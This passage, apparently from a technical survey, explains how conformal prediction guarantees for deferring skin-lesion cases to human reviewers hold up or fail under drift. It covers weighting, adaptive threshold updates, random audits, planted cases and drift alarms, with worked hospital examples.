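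Tibshirani and colleagues tested the correction on 1,503 noise measurements of aerofoils. They created a shift by choosing some kinds of measurement more often for the test, and repeated this over 5,000 random splits. Coverage was 82.2% without weights and 90.8% with the true weights, against a target of 90%. They also estimated the weights from the odds given by a classifier trained to tell calibration cases from new ones, which requires no answers for the new cases. Coverage with the estimated weights was 91.0%.

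*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) applies the same correction to expected losses, so it also works for the miss rate. The proof covers known weights and leaves estimated weights to future research.

Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, work out how much estimating the weights can weaken the guarantee. In their limit, an error in the weights matters only to the extent that risk varies between kinds of cases. They tested this on photographs of clothing, aiming for no more than 5% of calibration runs to end with an error rate above 10%. With well-estimated weights, 6.5% of runs exceeded that rate. When the classifier that estimated the weights had less suitable inputs, 28% exceeded it, and the effective sample size did not reveal the problem.

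Covariate-shift weights depend on each case's features. They remove the coverage gap completely if they are right, but have no guarantee if they are wrong. The weights of Barber and colleagues depend on something fixed in advance, such as a case's age. They allow for an unknown change, though coverage may then fall below 90%, and they keep the full 90% if nothing changed.

### Why reweighting cases cannot repair a change in reviewers

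The covariate-shift correction assumes that the outcome for a given case has the same distribution as before. When reviewers drift, this assumption still holds for label sets, but it fails for reviewer sets because their outcome is the list of reviewers who are right, and drift changes that list.

In the example with A and B, all cases are equally hard and the mix hasn't changed, so every weight is 1 and the correction has no effect. Other weights based on the cases wouldn't help either, because the calibration records contain old answers, and reweighting them can only produce an average of old miss rates. If asking only A had a miss rate of 5.5% on every kind of case, the reweighted miss rate is also 5.5%, even though the true rate is now 35%.

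Weights could fix this if they also depended on who was right. Cases on which only B was right have risen from 1% to 20% of the total, so each of those records would get a weight of 20. Each record on which both were right would get a weight of 3.3. The reweighted miss rate would then be 35%, although 500 weighted records would give an estimate only about as precise as 90 unweighted ones. But to calculate these weights, the hospital would have to know the reviewers' current accuracy, which it does not. Two recent extensions of risk control, *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) and *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), allow weights like these but assume they are known.

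Data on new cases alone can't be used to detect the problem, because the network's scores depend only on the photographs and so keep the same distribution however much the reviewers change. Lou and Luo argue that, in general, every statistic computed without new outcomes can look normal while the guarantee fails, and that the only check is to collect outcomes. Correia and Louizos, however, derive a limit without new answers from the lowest and highest scores that any answer could have. For the naive statistic, the lowest score would be zero, when nobody is right, and the highest would be the sum of all the reviewers' scores. This limit would be very loose, because it would have to allow for every possible change in the reviewers.

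Reweighting can help when the hospital knows what drives the drift and has recorded it. In the daily-cycle example, the hospital can treat the hour as part of the case. Reviewers then behave as before for a given photograph at a given hour, so a busier afternoon is an ordinary covariate shift. If afternoon cases rise from 50% to 80% of the total, weighting morning cases by 0.4 and afternoon cases by 1.6 restores average coverage to 90%. The effective sample size is still 74% of the original. Reweighting wouldn't work for a night shift if all the calibration cases came from the day, because there would be no night cases to reweight.

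*Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (Wang and Qiao, 2025) also allows the outcome for a given case to change. Its method combines many old records with fewer new ones whose outcomes are known. Its basic form assumes that the cases most likely to have a given outcome before the change are still the most likely to have it afterwards. Wang and Qiao developed the method for labels, but the outcome could also be whether a particular reviewer is right. General tiredness might then satisfy the assumption, if it made every case harder without changing which ones the reviewer finds easiest. A dermatologist who used to be best at melanomas and is now better at moles would violate it.

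## Adjusting the threshold as cases arrive

A hospital can't tell from old records how accurate its reviewers are today, however it weights them. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, instead adjusts the threshold after every new case, loosening it if the set missed the correct answer and tightening it otherwise. The long-run error rate then reaches its target no matter how the cases or the reviewers change, but the guarantee for the next case is much weaker.

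### The update

Suppose the hospital learns the correct diagnosis of each lesion before the next photograph arrives. Let e_t be 1 if the label set for case t missed the correct diagnosis and 0 if it contained it. The threshold q_t then moves as follows:

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(e_t − α),

where η is the step size. With a 10% error rate and a step of 0.05, a miss raises the threshold by 0.045, which makes later sets larger, and a success lowers it by 0.005. Nine successes cancel one miss, so the threshold stays level only while one set in ten misses.

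The original version adjusts the error rate instead of the threshold. It lowers a working error rate after a miss, raises it after a success, and uses that rate to set the threshold from recent calibration scores. Gibbs and Candès tested it on predictions of how much share prices would fluctuate, with a step of 0.005. They show results for four stocks, chosen from twelve because a fixed error rate clearly failed on them. The fixed version lost coverage on Fannie Mae, for instance, during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version's coverage over 500-day windows varied no more than chance would explain. A second test used vote counts from about 3,000 American counties, ordered from east to west. Coverage with a fixed rate fell sharply at each change of time zone, while adaptive coverage stayed near 90%.

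### Why the long-run error rate reaches its target

If we add up the updates over T cases, all the thresholds in between cancel, leaving

q_{T+1} − q_1 = η × (number of misses − αT).

The left side can't grow large when the scores lie between 0 and 1. Once the threshold reaches 1, the set contains every diagnosis and cannot miss, so the threshold must fall. Once it drops below 0, the set is empty and must miss, so the threshold rises. It therefore always stays between −ηα and 1 + η(1 − α). If it starts between 0 and 1 and α is at most 50%, dividing by ηT gives

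|share of misses − α| ≤ (1 + η(1 − α)) / (ηT).

This proof doesn't use probability, so the limit holds even if someone who knows the threshold chooses every case to defeat it. With a target error rate of 10% and a step of 0.05, the error rate is within 21 percentage points of the target after 100 cases and within 2.1 points after 1,000. Smaller steps make the limit looser. With the step of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, their version of the limit is still 18 points after 1,000 cases.

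### Long-run coverage and the next case

A hospital could reach 90% long-run coverage without looking at any photographs by listing all seven diagnoses for nine patients and none for the tenth, then repeating the pattern. Coverage would be zero for every tenth patient, and the hospital would know in advance which patients those were.

Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, measure the problem by the gap between each case's coverage and the target. They prove that a method can have perfect long-run coverage while using only empty and full sets, and that its gaps then average at least α. In the example, nine gaps of 10 points and one of 90 average 18 points. The ordinary marginal guarantee also allows full and empty sets chosen at random, but each new patient would then have a 90% chance of a full set, which the long-run guarantee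 doesn't ensure.

Adaptive conformal inference can produce almost the same pattern if the step is too large. With a step of 10, a miss raises the threshold by 9 and a success lowers it by 1. If the threshold starts at 0.5, only one set in every ten depends on the scores, and nearly all the others contain every diagnosis. Yet after 100 cases the limit on the long-run error is only 1 point, compared with 21 for a step of 0.05, so a tight long-run limit can be a sign of useless sets.

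Gibbs and Candès also prove a result about single cases, but it requires more assumptions. An unseen state must govern the data, the system must have run long enough to settle, and the best working error rate must change slowly. If that rate moves by 0.0002 per case on average and the scores are ideal, the best step size is 0.02. The typical (root-mean-square) gap between a case's error probability and the target is then at most about 14 percentage points. With a 10% target, this would allow an error probability of 24% on a given case.

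### Stronger guarantees

Recent work shows that part of this instability comes from controlling the long-run rate too tightly. With a step of 0.05, the number of misses stays within 21 of its target however long the system runs. Sets with an error rate of exactly 10% would stray from that target by about 95 misses over 100,000 independent cases, by chance alone. To stay within 21, the system has to keep moving the threshold away from its correct value.

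Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, find that the loss of per-case accuracy depends on how fast the permitted deviation in the number of misses grows with the number of cases, T. If it grows at least as fast as √T, a method can stay within the limit on every sequence of cases and still match the per-case accuracy of split conformal prediction, up to a constant factor, when the cases are independent and don't drift. If it grows more slowly, some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. With a permitted deviation of √T and a 10% error rate, for example, the number of misses after 400 cases must lie between 20 and 60. Their method uses the ordinary split conformal set unless the next result could break the limit, in which case it outputs a full or an empty set. When the data didn't drift, this method stayed closer to the ideal sets than adaptive conformal inference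 with shrinking steps.

A hospital should drop the lower limit on misses, because enforcing it can require an empty reviewer set, which would mean deliberately asking nobody about a deferred case. The upper limit would still hold, because including every reviewer is enough to prevent excess misses. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep the sets informative when the data drift.

Liang and colleagues' method for handling drift keeps a threshold for a while and checks whether any recent stretch of cases has had more or fewer misses than chance would explain. If so, it starts calibrating again on new cases. If the cases are independent and change abruptly N times, the per-case gaps over T cases add up to at most about √((N + 1)T), apart from constant and logarithmic factors. For three changes in 10,000 cases, that is an average gap of 2 points before those factors. Under steady drift of 0.0002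 per case, the same theory gives an average gap of about 6 points, which doesn't shrink as cases accumulate. In the worst case, no method that sets its threshold from past scores can do much better.

The omitted factors are so large that, with the alarm level used in the proof and a 10% error rate, the alarm could not go off until about the 17,000th case, even if every set missed. A hospital would need a far more sensitive alarm, which the proof would not cover.

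Another approach requires the right coverage within chosen groups of cases. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) requires it among cases that received the same threshold. This rules out alternating between full and empty sets, because coverage is zero among the cases with empty sets. *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth, 2025) extends the adaptive update to groups that can overlap, such as afternoon cases and suspected melanomas. Each group has its own number, and a case's threshold is the sum of the numbers for its groups. When a set misses, all of those numbers go up. This would correct a regular afternoon dip in coverage, but the guarantee within each group is still a long-run average.

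Other methods aim for smaller sets or a quicker response. *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026) combines the adaptive update with calibration that gives more weight to similar cases. *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (2025) revises past predictions whenever a new result arrives. In the paper's tests on numerical outcomes, the predicted ranges were up to about 30% narrower than those of existing online methods.

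### When a person proposes the set

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, apply the adaptive update to sets that a person and an AI build together. A doctor first proposes a set of plausible diagnoses, and the AI then removes some and adds others. The final set should be as small as possible on average, subject to two limits:

- when the doctor's set contains the correct diagnosis, the AI removes it at most a share ε of the time
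- when the doctor's set lacks the correct diagnosis, the final set still lacks it at most a share δ of the time.

Noorani and colleagues call a failure of the first kind counterfactual harm, and they use complementarity to mean the AI's recovery of diagnoses the doctor missed. They prove that the best set uses two probability thresholds, one for diagnoses the doctor proposed and another for the rest. The AI should include every diagnosis that meets its threshold, because each one adds the same amount to the size of the set, but more probable ones do more to meet one of the limits.

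Suppose the doctor proposes mole and keratosis. The AI keeps a proposed diagnosis if its probability is at least 5% and adds any other diagnosis that reaches 40%. If the AI gives melanoma 55%, mole 40% and keratosis 3%, it removes keratosis and adds melanoma.

With exchangeable cases, the system can set each threshold by split conformal prediction, using only the calibration cases on which the doctor's set did or did not contain the correct answer. In the online version, only one threshold moves after each case. Let b be the threshold for proposed labels and a the threshold for the others, both applied to one minus the model's probability:

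- if the doctor's set contained the correct answer, b increases by η(1 − ε) if the AI removed it and decreases by ηε if the AI kept it
- if the doctor's set lacked the correct answer, a increases by η(1 − δ) if the AI failed to add it and decreases by ηδ if the AI added it.

The telescoping sum applies to each threshold separately. The share of proposed correct answers that the AI removes is within (1 + η × max(ε, 1 − ε)) / (ηN) of ε, where N counts only cases on which the doctor's set contained the correct answer. If the target ε and the step size η are both 0.05, this limit is about 21 percentage points after 100 such cases and 2 after 1,000. The same formula holds for δ, with N counting the cases on which the doctor's set missed the correct answer. This second limit tightens slowly when the doctor is good. If the doctor's set contains the correct answer 87% of the time, 1,000 misses take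 about 7,700 patients to collect.

Noorani and colleagues tested the offline version on ImageNet-16H, which has 1,200 photographs with added noise in 16 classes, and on DDXPlus, which has synthetic patient records. Each cell in the table gives coverage and average set size.

| Task and human set | Human alone | Human and AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, high noise, one label | 72%, 1.00 | 88%, 1.36 | 88%, 1.48 |
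| Photographs, high noise, two labels | 80%, 2.00 | 90%, 1.49 | 91%, 1.65 |
| Photographs, lower noise, one label | 93%, 1.00 | 98%, 1.43 | 98%, 2.27 |
| Photographs, lower noise, two labels | 96%, 2.00 | 98%, 1.77 | 98%, 2.10 |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4o, one label | 71%, 1.00 | 90%, 2.84 | 88%, 4.64 |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4o, up to two labels | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 3.14 | 90%, 9.12 |
| Diagnosis with GPT-5, one label | 71%, 1.00 | 91%, 1.59 | 91%, 1.76 |
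| Diagnosis with GPT-5, up to two labels | 87%, 1.95 | 93%, 1.65 | 93%, 1.95 |

The combined sets had higher coverage than the human sets in every row, and were smaller than the AI's own sets at similar coverage. With the weaker model, GPT-4o, the combined sets were larger than the human sets. But no individual proposed any of the human sets. For the photographs, each human set contains the labels that several people chose most often, and for the patients, it contains the top entries in a list from a rule-based diagnostic program.

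The online tests changed conditions partway through or gradually. In one, the human sets grew from the two most popular labels to the top three. In others, the noise level fell, the patients became older, or the photographs showed classes absent from calibration. The online version stayed close to both targets throughout, while results with fixed thresholds drifted away from them and didn't return.

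These results are weaker evidence than they appear. The plots show averages since the start of the run, which the telescoping sum forces towards the target, so they can hide a bad period just after a change. In the test of human strategy, the researchers had tuned the fixed thresholds on one-label sets, so those thresholds were a poor match from the outset. Noorani and colleagues use "Human-to-AI Adaptation" to mean people changing their proposals in response to the AI, but in this test the researchers changed the size of the sets, and the people who had labelled the photographs were not responding to the AI.

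Drift in the doctor's accuracy can also lower the coverage of the final sets while both limits hold. With ε at 2% and δ at 45%, as in the table's last row, a doctor whose sets contain the correct answer 87% of the time should have final coverage of about 92%. If the doctor's figure drops to 71%, final coverage drops to about 86%. The AI still removes 2% of the correct answers the doctor proposed and fails to recover 45% of those the doctor missed, but coverage falls because the doctor now misses more of them.

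### The same update for reviewer sets

The miss rate for reviewer sets counts partial misses, so its update needs a loss between 0 and 1 in place of e_t. Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022) prove in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* that the long-run average of any bounded loss reaches its target if the full set's loss is always below the target and the empty set's loss is always above it. In their test on predicting distances in road images, the predicted ranges covered 80.00% of pixels on average, against a target of 80%.

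None of these papers applies the update to reviewer sets. The derivation below therefore has no published source, but it takes only a few steps. Suppose the scores lie strictly between 0 and 1, as one-vs-all scores do, and that reviewer j is in the set when s_j > 1 − λ. The set is empty when λ is 0 or less and contains everyone when λ is 1 or more. After each deferred case, the hospital calculates the loss L_t, the share of correct reviewers whom the set left out, which requires every reviewer's answer. It then sets

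λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(L_t − α).

Adding up the updates over T cases gives

average miss rate = α + (λ_{T+1} − λ_1) / (ηT).

When λ is 1 or more, the set leaves nobody out, so the loss is zero and λ falls. From below 1, λ can rise by at most η(1 − α) in one step. It therefore never exceeds 1 + η(1 − α), and

average miss rate ≤ α + (1 + η(1 − α) − λ_1) / (ηT).

With a 10% target, a step of 0.05 and λ starting at 0, the average miss rate is at most 12.1% after 1,000 cases. If the hospital starts by asking everyone, with λ at 1, the limit is 10.9% after 100 cases and 10.1% after 1,000. These limits hold even if reviewers tire, lapse suddenly, improve unevenly or change in any way from working with AI.

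The system can meet its target on average and still handle individual cases badly, as the example with reviewers A and B shows. Suppose the network always gives A a score of 0.9 and B a score of 0.1, so the system asks only A when λ is between 0.1 and 0.9. Before any drift, this misses 5.5% of correct reviewers. Because that is below the 10% target, λ keeps falling until the system sometimes asks nobody, which in the long run would happen in about 5% of cases. The hospital can prevent this by setting a minimum λ that always keeps A in the set. The upper limit on the miss rate still holds, because the minimum can only raise λ.

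Now A's accuracy falls to 60% and B's rises to 50%. The miss rate when the system asks only A is 35%, so λ rises by 0.0125 per case on average, and the system takes about 64 cases to start asking B. After that, it asks both reviewers on about 71% of cases and only A on the rest. The average miss rate settles at 10%, but the rate is still 35% on cases where the system asks only A, and zero where it asks both. All the cases are equally hard, so which patients get a second opinion depends only on the results for earlier patients.

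### Cases on which no reviewer is right

The loss is defined as zero when no reviewer is right, so the case counts as a success and the update lowers λ. This makes the set smaller when the reviewers are performing worst.

Suppose the next 100 deferred cases all show a new skin condition that none of the reviewers recognizes. With a 10% target and a step of 0.05, λ drops by 0.005 on each case, so if it started at 0.6, it ends at 0.1. The system at first selected everyone with an estimated chance of being right above 40%, and now it selects only those above 90%. Without a floor on λ, another 200 such cases would bring it to −0.9. Even if the reviewers then learned to recognize the condition, the system would select nobody for at least 20 more cases while λ climbed back to zero. The limit on the average miss rate would still hold, because the earlier cases, which each counted as zero, offset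 these misses.

Feldman and colleagues' conditions rule out this situation because they require the empty set to have a loss above the target. Recording a loss of 1 on these cases would violate their other condition, as it would for ordinary conformal risk control. If more than 10% of cases had no reviewer who was right, λ would rise without limit, and the system would eventually ask every reviewer about every case and still miss the target.

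A better fix is to leave λ unchanged when no reviewer is right. On the remaining cases, the empty set has a loss of 1 and the full set has a loss of 0, so both conditions hold. Without a floor, the average miss rate on those cases is within (1 + η(1 − α)) / (ηR) of its target, where R is the number of cases on which someone was right. With a floor, the upper limit still applies. If someone was right on 627 of 1,000 cases, that limit is 3.3 percentage points above the target.

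This stops the sets from shrinking for the wrong reason, but the decisions can still be wrong. In the earlier example where A and B tire equally, asking only A misses 7.4% of the correct reviewers on cases where someone is right. That is still below 10%, so the repaired update does not add B. A hospital would have to track separately how often nobody is right to notice the change.

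## Reviewers who were not asked and cases with no known answer

A hospital can't update the threshold for reviewer sets from its ordinary records, because it hears only from the reviewers it asked and often never learns the correct diagnosis.

### What ordinary records leave out

Suppose a set contains three of ten reviewers, and two of the three are right. The hospital has no record of whether the other seven would have been right. The loss is zero if none of them would have been, and 78% if all of them would have been, because the set then left out seven of the nine correct reviewers.

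Collecting more records of this kind doesn't help. Tu and Giesecke (2026) prove this in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* for methods that receive only some outcomes. If outcomes are known for 30% of cases, and 10% of those are misses, the overall miss probability could be anywhere from 3% to 73%, because every value in that range is consistent with the same records. Only an assumption about how outcomes become known can narrow the range, and the simplest is that it happens at random.

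Hospitals rarely learn the outcomes of a random sample of cases. Suppose 1,000 deferred lesions include 100 melanomas and 900 moles, and the reviewers send 80 of the melanomas and 90 of the moles for biopsy. Their decisions are right on 890 lesions, or 89%. Among the 170 biopsied lesions, they were right on 80, or 47%. If the hospital assumes that every lesion without a biopsy was a mole, it calculates 91%, because it counts the 20 missed melanomas as correct decisions.

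A less demanding target is for at least one reviewer in the set to be right, and checking this requires no answers from reviewers outside the set. Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback*, control how often at least one chosen option succeeds. In their example, a ride-sharing platform chooses which drivers to notify and sees only whether the request was matched to one of them. A hospital could track its reviewer sets in the same way if it knew the correct diagnosis.

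But their guarantee assumes that choosing everyone always succeeds. In the earlier example, reviewers A and B are wrong together on 9% of cases, so the system cannot reach a 95% target and would end up asking both about every case. For the miss rate, the solution was to leave the threshold unchanged when nobody is right. To do the same here, the hospital would have to ask everyone to find out when that happens. Even if the system met its target, a single correct reviewer can still lose a majority vote.

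### Why an underrated reviewer stays underrated

Missing answers cause the most harm when the system uses its own records to choose reviewers. Suppose it ranks reviewers by their share of correct answers, starting with five cases each. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time has about a 6% chance of getting at most two of the five right. If enough colleagues have stable records of 60%, the system stops asking this reviewer, whose record stays at 40% or lower. With ten such reviewers, there is a 45% chance that at least one starts this badly.

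A reviewer who is overestimated after a lucky start gets more cases, and these bring their recorded accuracy down to its true level. Over time, the remaining errors are therefore mostly underestimates.

The same thing happens to a reviewer who has a bad afternoon and recovers overnight. The system of Mou and colleagues, for example, checks a reviewer's answers only on deferred cases and otherwise carries the last result forward. Improvement can go unseen too. In the earlier example where only B improved, a hospital that asked only A would have found A right as often as before, while the miss rate rose to 27.5%.

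Some systems break the loop by occasionally choosing reviewers at random. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* does this, but its guarantee is for total loss, not coverage. Another idea is to fill gaps in a reviewer's record with the records of similar colleagues. Tu and Giesecke's method combines this borrowing with the adaptive update. In a test on hourly stock returns, with a 90% coverage target and outcomes available in a fifth of the rounds, it achieved 85% coverage for the worst-covered tenth of stocks, compared with 64% for ordinary split conformal prediction. But they prove that one cannot tell from past data whether the borrowed records match the current behaviour of the reviewer or stock they stand in for, even if every past outcome is known.

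### When the deferral rule changes

The threshold for reviewer sets comes from deferred cases, so it can go out of date even if neither the patients nor the reviewers change. Suppose the miss rate is 5% on blurred photographs and 20% on rare conditions. If two thirds of deferred cases are blurred photographs and one third are rare conditions, the average miss rate is 10%. The hospital then improves its network, which now handles most blurred photographs. Rare conditions become 80% of deferred cases, and the average miss rate rises to 17%.

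Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that coverage on selected cases can be far below the nominal rate. The remedy is to calibrate on cases that the same rule would have selected. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) does this by building a reference set of calibration cases that are exchangeable with the new case, given that the new case was selected. If the deferral rule is fixed, the hospital can apply it to the calibration cases and keep those the rule would defer. If the rule later changes, this works only if the original calibration cases included some that the old rule left with the network. A hospital that expects to update its network should therefore draw calibration cases from all incoming cases, although many of the reviewers' answers will then go unused.

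A rule that depends on earlier decisions needs more care. For instance, a hospital might defer less readily once it has already deferred many cases that day. Sale and Ramdas (2025), in *Online Selective Conformal Prediction*, show that applying the current rule to all past cases can fail, because those cases helped to shape the rule and the new case did not. They also find that a published method for this problem lacks the coverage guarantee its developers claimed. Two of their valid options are:

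- calibrate on a separate batch of cases that never influenced the rule, keeping those it would now defer
- use a past case only if the current rule would defer it and every earlier rule would have treated it the same way as the new case.

The second option can leave very few cases. In a simulation with ten separate cases and twenty incoming ones, about 18% of the predicted ranges were infinitely wide. This option also requires a rule that depends only on earlier decisions, so it doesn't work with a rejector that the hospital retrains on reviewers' answers. A separate batch would still work after retraining if none of its cases were used in the retraining. Both options assume that the underlying data are exchangeable, so neither corrects for reviewer drift. Adaptive conformal inference can run on the deferred cases alone without that assumption, but it guarantees coverage only as a long-run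 average.

### Learning from partial feedback

Several recent methods keep label sets calibrated when the correct answer is sometimes hidden. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) assumes that the correct label is revealed only when the set contains it. The method can then calculate what result every other threshold would have given, but when the set misses the label, it can establish only that smaller sets would have missed it too. This feedback is enough for a long-run guarantee, even if someone chooses each case in response to the method's earlier choices.

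*Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) presents an earlier method for the same kind of feedback, which assumes independent cases from one distribution. When Yang and colleagues let the scores change over time, the method's error rate kept falling instead of settling at the 15% target. *Efficient Online Set-valued Classification with Bandit Feedback* (Wang and Qiao, 2024) presents a method that uses even less information, only whether the single label it chose was right. According to Yang and colleagues, its guarantee also relies on independent cases from one distribution.

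None of this applies to the miss rate, because several reviewers can be right about the same case. Once we know a case's one correct label, we know all the other labels are wrong. But knowing that one reviewer is right doesn't tell us whether anyone outside the set was also right.

In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) describe a method that, on each case, asks for the correct label with a small fixed probability and otherwise outputs a set. Each label shows how every threshold would have done on that case, and the method uses no feedback from the sets. For 10,000 cases, the recommended query rate is 4.6%. With 32 possible thresholds, the guaranteed expected coverage is then 22 percentage points below the chosen level, so a setting of 90% guarantees only 68%.

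In practice, coverage was much higher than the guarantee. One test sorted prompts to AI models into a safe class and 13 kinds of risk. The classifier was right on 79% of ordinary prompts but only 59% of prompts rewritten to evade it. On the rewritten prompts, with correct labels for about 5% of them and a setting of 75%, coverage was 72%, compared with a guarantee of about 48%. The average set held three of the 14 classes. Skalse and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, using past results to time the queries is no better than querying at a fixed rate. But they assume the sequence of cases is fixed in advance, which rules out people who change their behaviour in response to being asked.

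### Random audits

A hospital can measure the miss rate by auditing a random sample of deferred cases, which means asking every reviewer about each case and establishing the correct diagnosis. Suppose 10,000 deferred cases arrive, the system asks three of ten reviewers on average, and the hospital audits 5% of cases. Each of the 500 audits needs seven extra reviews on average, which adds 3,500 reviews to the usual 30,000, an increase of about 12%.

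The extra work falls mainly on the people the system seldom asks:

| Share of cases on which the system asks the reviewer | Ordinary reviews | Extra reviews | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 30% | 3,000 | 350 | 12% |
| 5% | 500 | 475 | 95% |

The hospital could instead use the same 3,500 reviews to ask one randomly chosen extra reviewer on 35% of cases. This would track each reviewer's accuracy and stop underestimates from reinforcing themselves. But it wouldn't give the miss rate, which depends on how many reviewers are right on the same case.

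With full audits, the system can apply the adaptive update after each audit and leave the threshold λ alone in between. With a 10% target, a step of 0.05 and λ starting at zero, the average miss rate on the 500 audits is at most

10% + 1.045 / (0.05 × 500) = 14.2%.

This upper limit also applies to the expected miss rate over all 10,000 cases, as long as the system fixes each set before a random draw decides whether to audit the case. Every case then has the same 5% chance of an audit, whatever its loss. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) gives a bound for losses that are revealed at random, which is also 4.2 percentage points here. If the hospital starts with λ at 1, so that the system asks everyone, the upper limit is only 0.2 points above the target. But λ falls by at most 0.005 per audit, so the system would ask far more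 than three reviewers for a long time.

The audits' estimate of the miss rate over the 10,000 cases also has sampling error, with a standard deviation of up to about 1.5 points.

The hospital may want to audit doubtful cases more often. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) addresses a similar problem, in which a robot only sometimes sees what its human supervisor would have done. Its method divides each threshold update by the probability of seeing the answer, so an audited case that had a 2% chance of being chosen moves the threshold five times as far as one that had a 10% chance. Every case must have some chance of an audit. The paper states its limit for the actual error rate, but the limit can hold only on average over the random choice of audits, because an unlucky choice can skip most of the misses.

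Audits also make the system slow to react. When A got worse and B got better, the update needed about 64 results before the system started asking B. If one case in 20 is audited, that takes about 1,280 deferred cases, with a miss rate of 35% in the meantime. A reviewer's lapse of a few minutes would usually be over before the next audit.

Reactions are even slower when the diagnosis takes weeks. For results that arrive up to d audits late, Wang and Simeone's limit after T audits is 1/(ηT) + (d + 1)/T, where η is the step size. If 50 more audits begin before a result arrives, the limit after 500 audits rises from 4.2 to 14.2 points. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) notes that the threshold can also overshoot, because the system makes several predictions before any results show the effect of an update.

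For hospitals that can follow only a few patients at a time, Wang and Simeone propose choosing whom to follow at random and giving those results more weight. The long-run loss approaches its target even if a hospital can follow only one patient at a time. But for 500 audits and a delay of 50, their general bound for limited capacity exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

All these calculations assume that reviewers treat an audit like any other case. The hospital can hide that it has asked all ten, but a mole specialist who suddenly receives a suspected keratosis may guess. Some reviewers will take more care if they suspect an audit, and others will take less if they think nine colleagues are also looking, so the audits won't measure ordinary performance. The extra reviews also lengthen working sessions, so auditing could cause some of the drift it is meant to detect.

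### Planted cases

The hospital can plant old cases with known answers among the new ones, which gives results immediately instead of after a diagnosis. Planting 500 cases and asking all ten reviewers about each takes 5,000 extra reviews, compared with 3,500 for audits, because none of the reviews helps a current patient. Planting comparable cases every month also keeps their difficulty steady, so a fall in accuracy suggests a change in the reviewers rather than in the patients.

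Airports have long used this method, which they call threat image projection. Software adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. After the screener decides, the software reveals that the threat was artificial and records whether the screener caught it. This gives screeners feedback and exposes them to threats they would almost never see otherwise.

The airport records measure missed threats but not false alarms, because nobody planted anything in the ordinary bags. Screeners can also learn to recognize the planted images, either because the library is limited or because visual flaws give them away. Results for one person are noisy. If a screener catches 80 of 100 planted threats, the estimated detection rate has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

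Planting also changes the task by making targets more common. Laboratory studies of visual search have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If 1% of a reviewer's real cases are cancers, and planted cancers raise the figure to 3%, the reviewer may catch a larger share of both the real and the planted cancers. That is good for patients, but the measured accuracy then applies only while the planting continues.

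Planted cases are hard to use for setting a conformal threshold, mainly because they are not exchangeable with new ones. A hospital is most likely to know the correct answer for lesions that somebody found suspicious enough to biopsy. In the earlier example, 47% of biopsied lesions were melanomas, compared with 10% of all deferred lesions. Reweighting can correct the proportion of melanomas, but it can't add the kinds of lesion that nobody sent for biopsy. Planted cases are therefore better for detecting that a reviewer has changed than for restoring a guarantee.

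### An alarm for drift

A hospital that collects audits can also test whether the audits are still exchangeable. The standard tool is Vovk and colleagues' conformal test martingale. It tracks the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets against exchangeability and is unlikely to get rich unless the assumption is false.

1. Give each audit a score, for example the naive statistic for reviewer sets.
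2. Rank the new score among all the scores so far, with a random draw to break ties. If the cases are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, whatever the earlier ranks were.
3. Start with a stake of 1. Multiply it by 1.4 if the new score is in the top half and by 0.6 if it is in the bottom half, with a coin toss for a middle rank.
4. Raise the alarm if the stake reaches 100.

Under exchangeability the two factors average 1, so the expected stake never grows. Ville's inequality then implies that the stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long the system runs. By contrast, a hospital that ran an ordinary test at the 1% level every week would eventually get a false alarm.

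If reviewers change so that 70% of new scores fall in the top half, the stake typically grows by about 8.6% per audit. Starting from 1, it reaches 100 after about 56 audits, which takes about 1,120 deferred cases at the 5% audit rate.

The alarm is much slower if the change comes late. While nothing is wrong, the stake typically shrinks by about 8% per audit, so after 500 audits without a change it is around 10⁻¹⁹. If 70% of scores then kept landing in the top half, the stake would take another 530 audits to get back to 1. It would actually take longer, because that share would fall as each new score joined the comparison group.

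The hospital can reduce this problem by averaging ten stakes and starting to bet each one at a different time. The average has the same 1% limit on false alarms. A stake first bet just as the change begins must reach about 1,000 to bring the average to 100, which takes about 84 audits.

An alarm is evidence that the cases are not exchangeable, but the guarantee may still hold. When A and B tired equally, a test that bet on falling accuracy would eventually have raised an alarm, even though the miss rate fell. The hospital should check the miss rate on recent audits before it replaces the threshold.

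The alarm can stay silent even if the sets aren't valid. There may have been too few audits, or the change may have been too brief. The test is designed to detect higher scores, so falling scores move it further from an alarm, and it can't detect a change that leaves the ranks unchanged. It may also have started too late. If B improved after calibration but before the first audit, and nothing has changed since, the audits are exchangeable with one another. The alarm will then probably stay silent while the miss rate remains at 27.5%. To detect such a change, the hospital has to begin the sequence with the original calibration cases.

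## Deferral models that track each reviewer's condition

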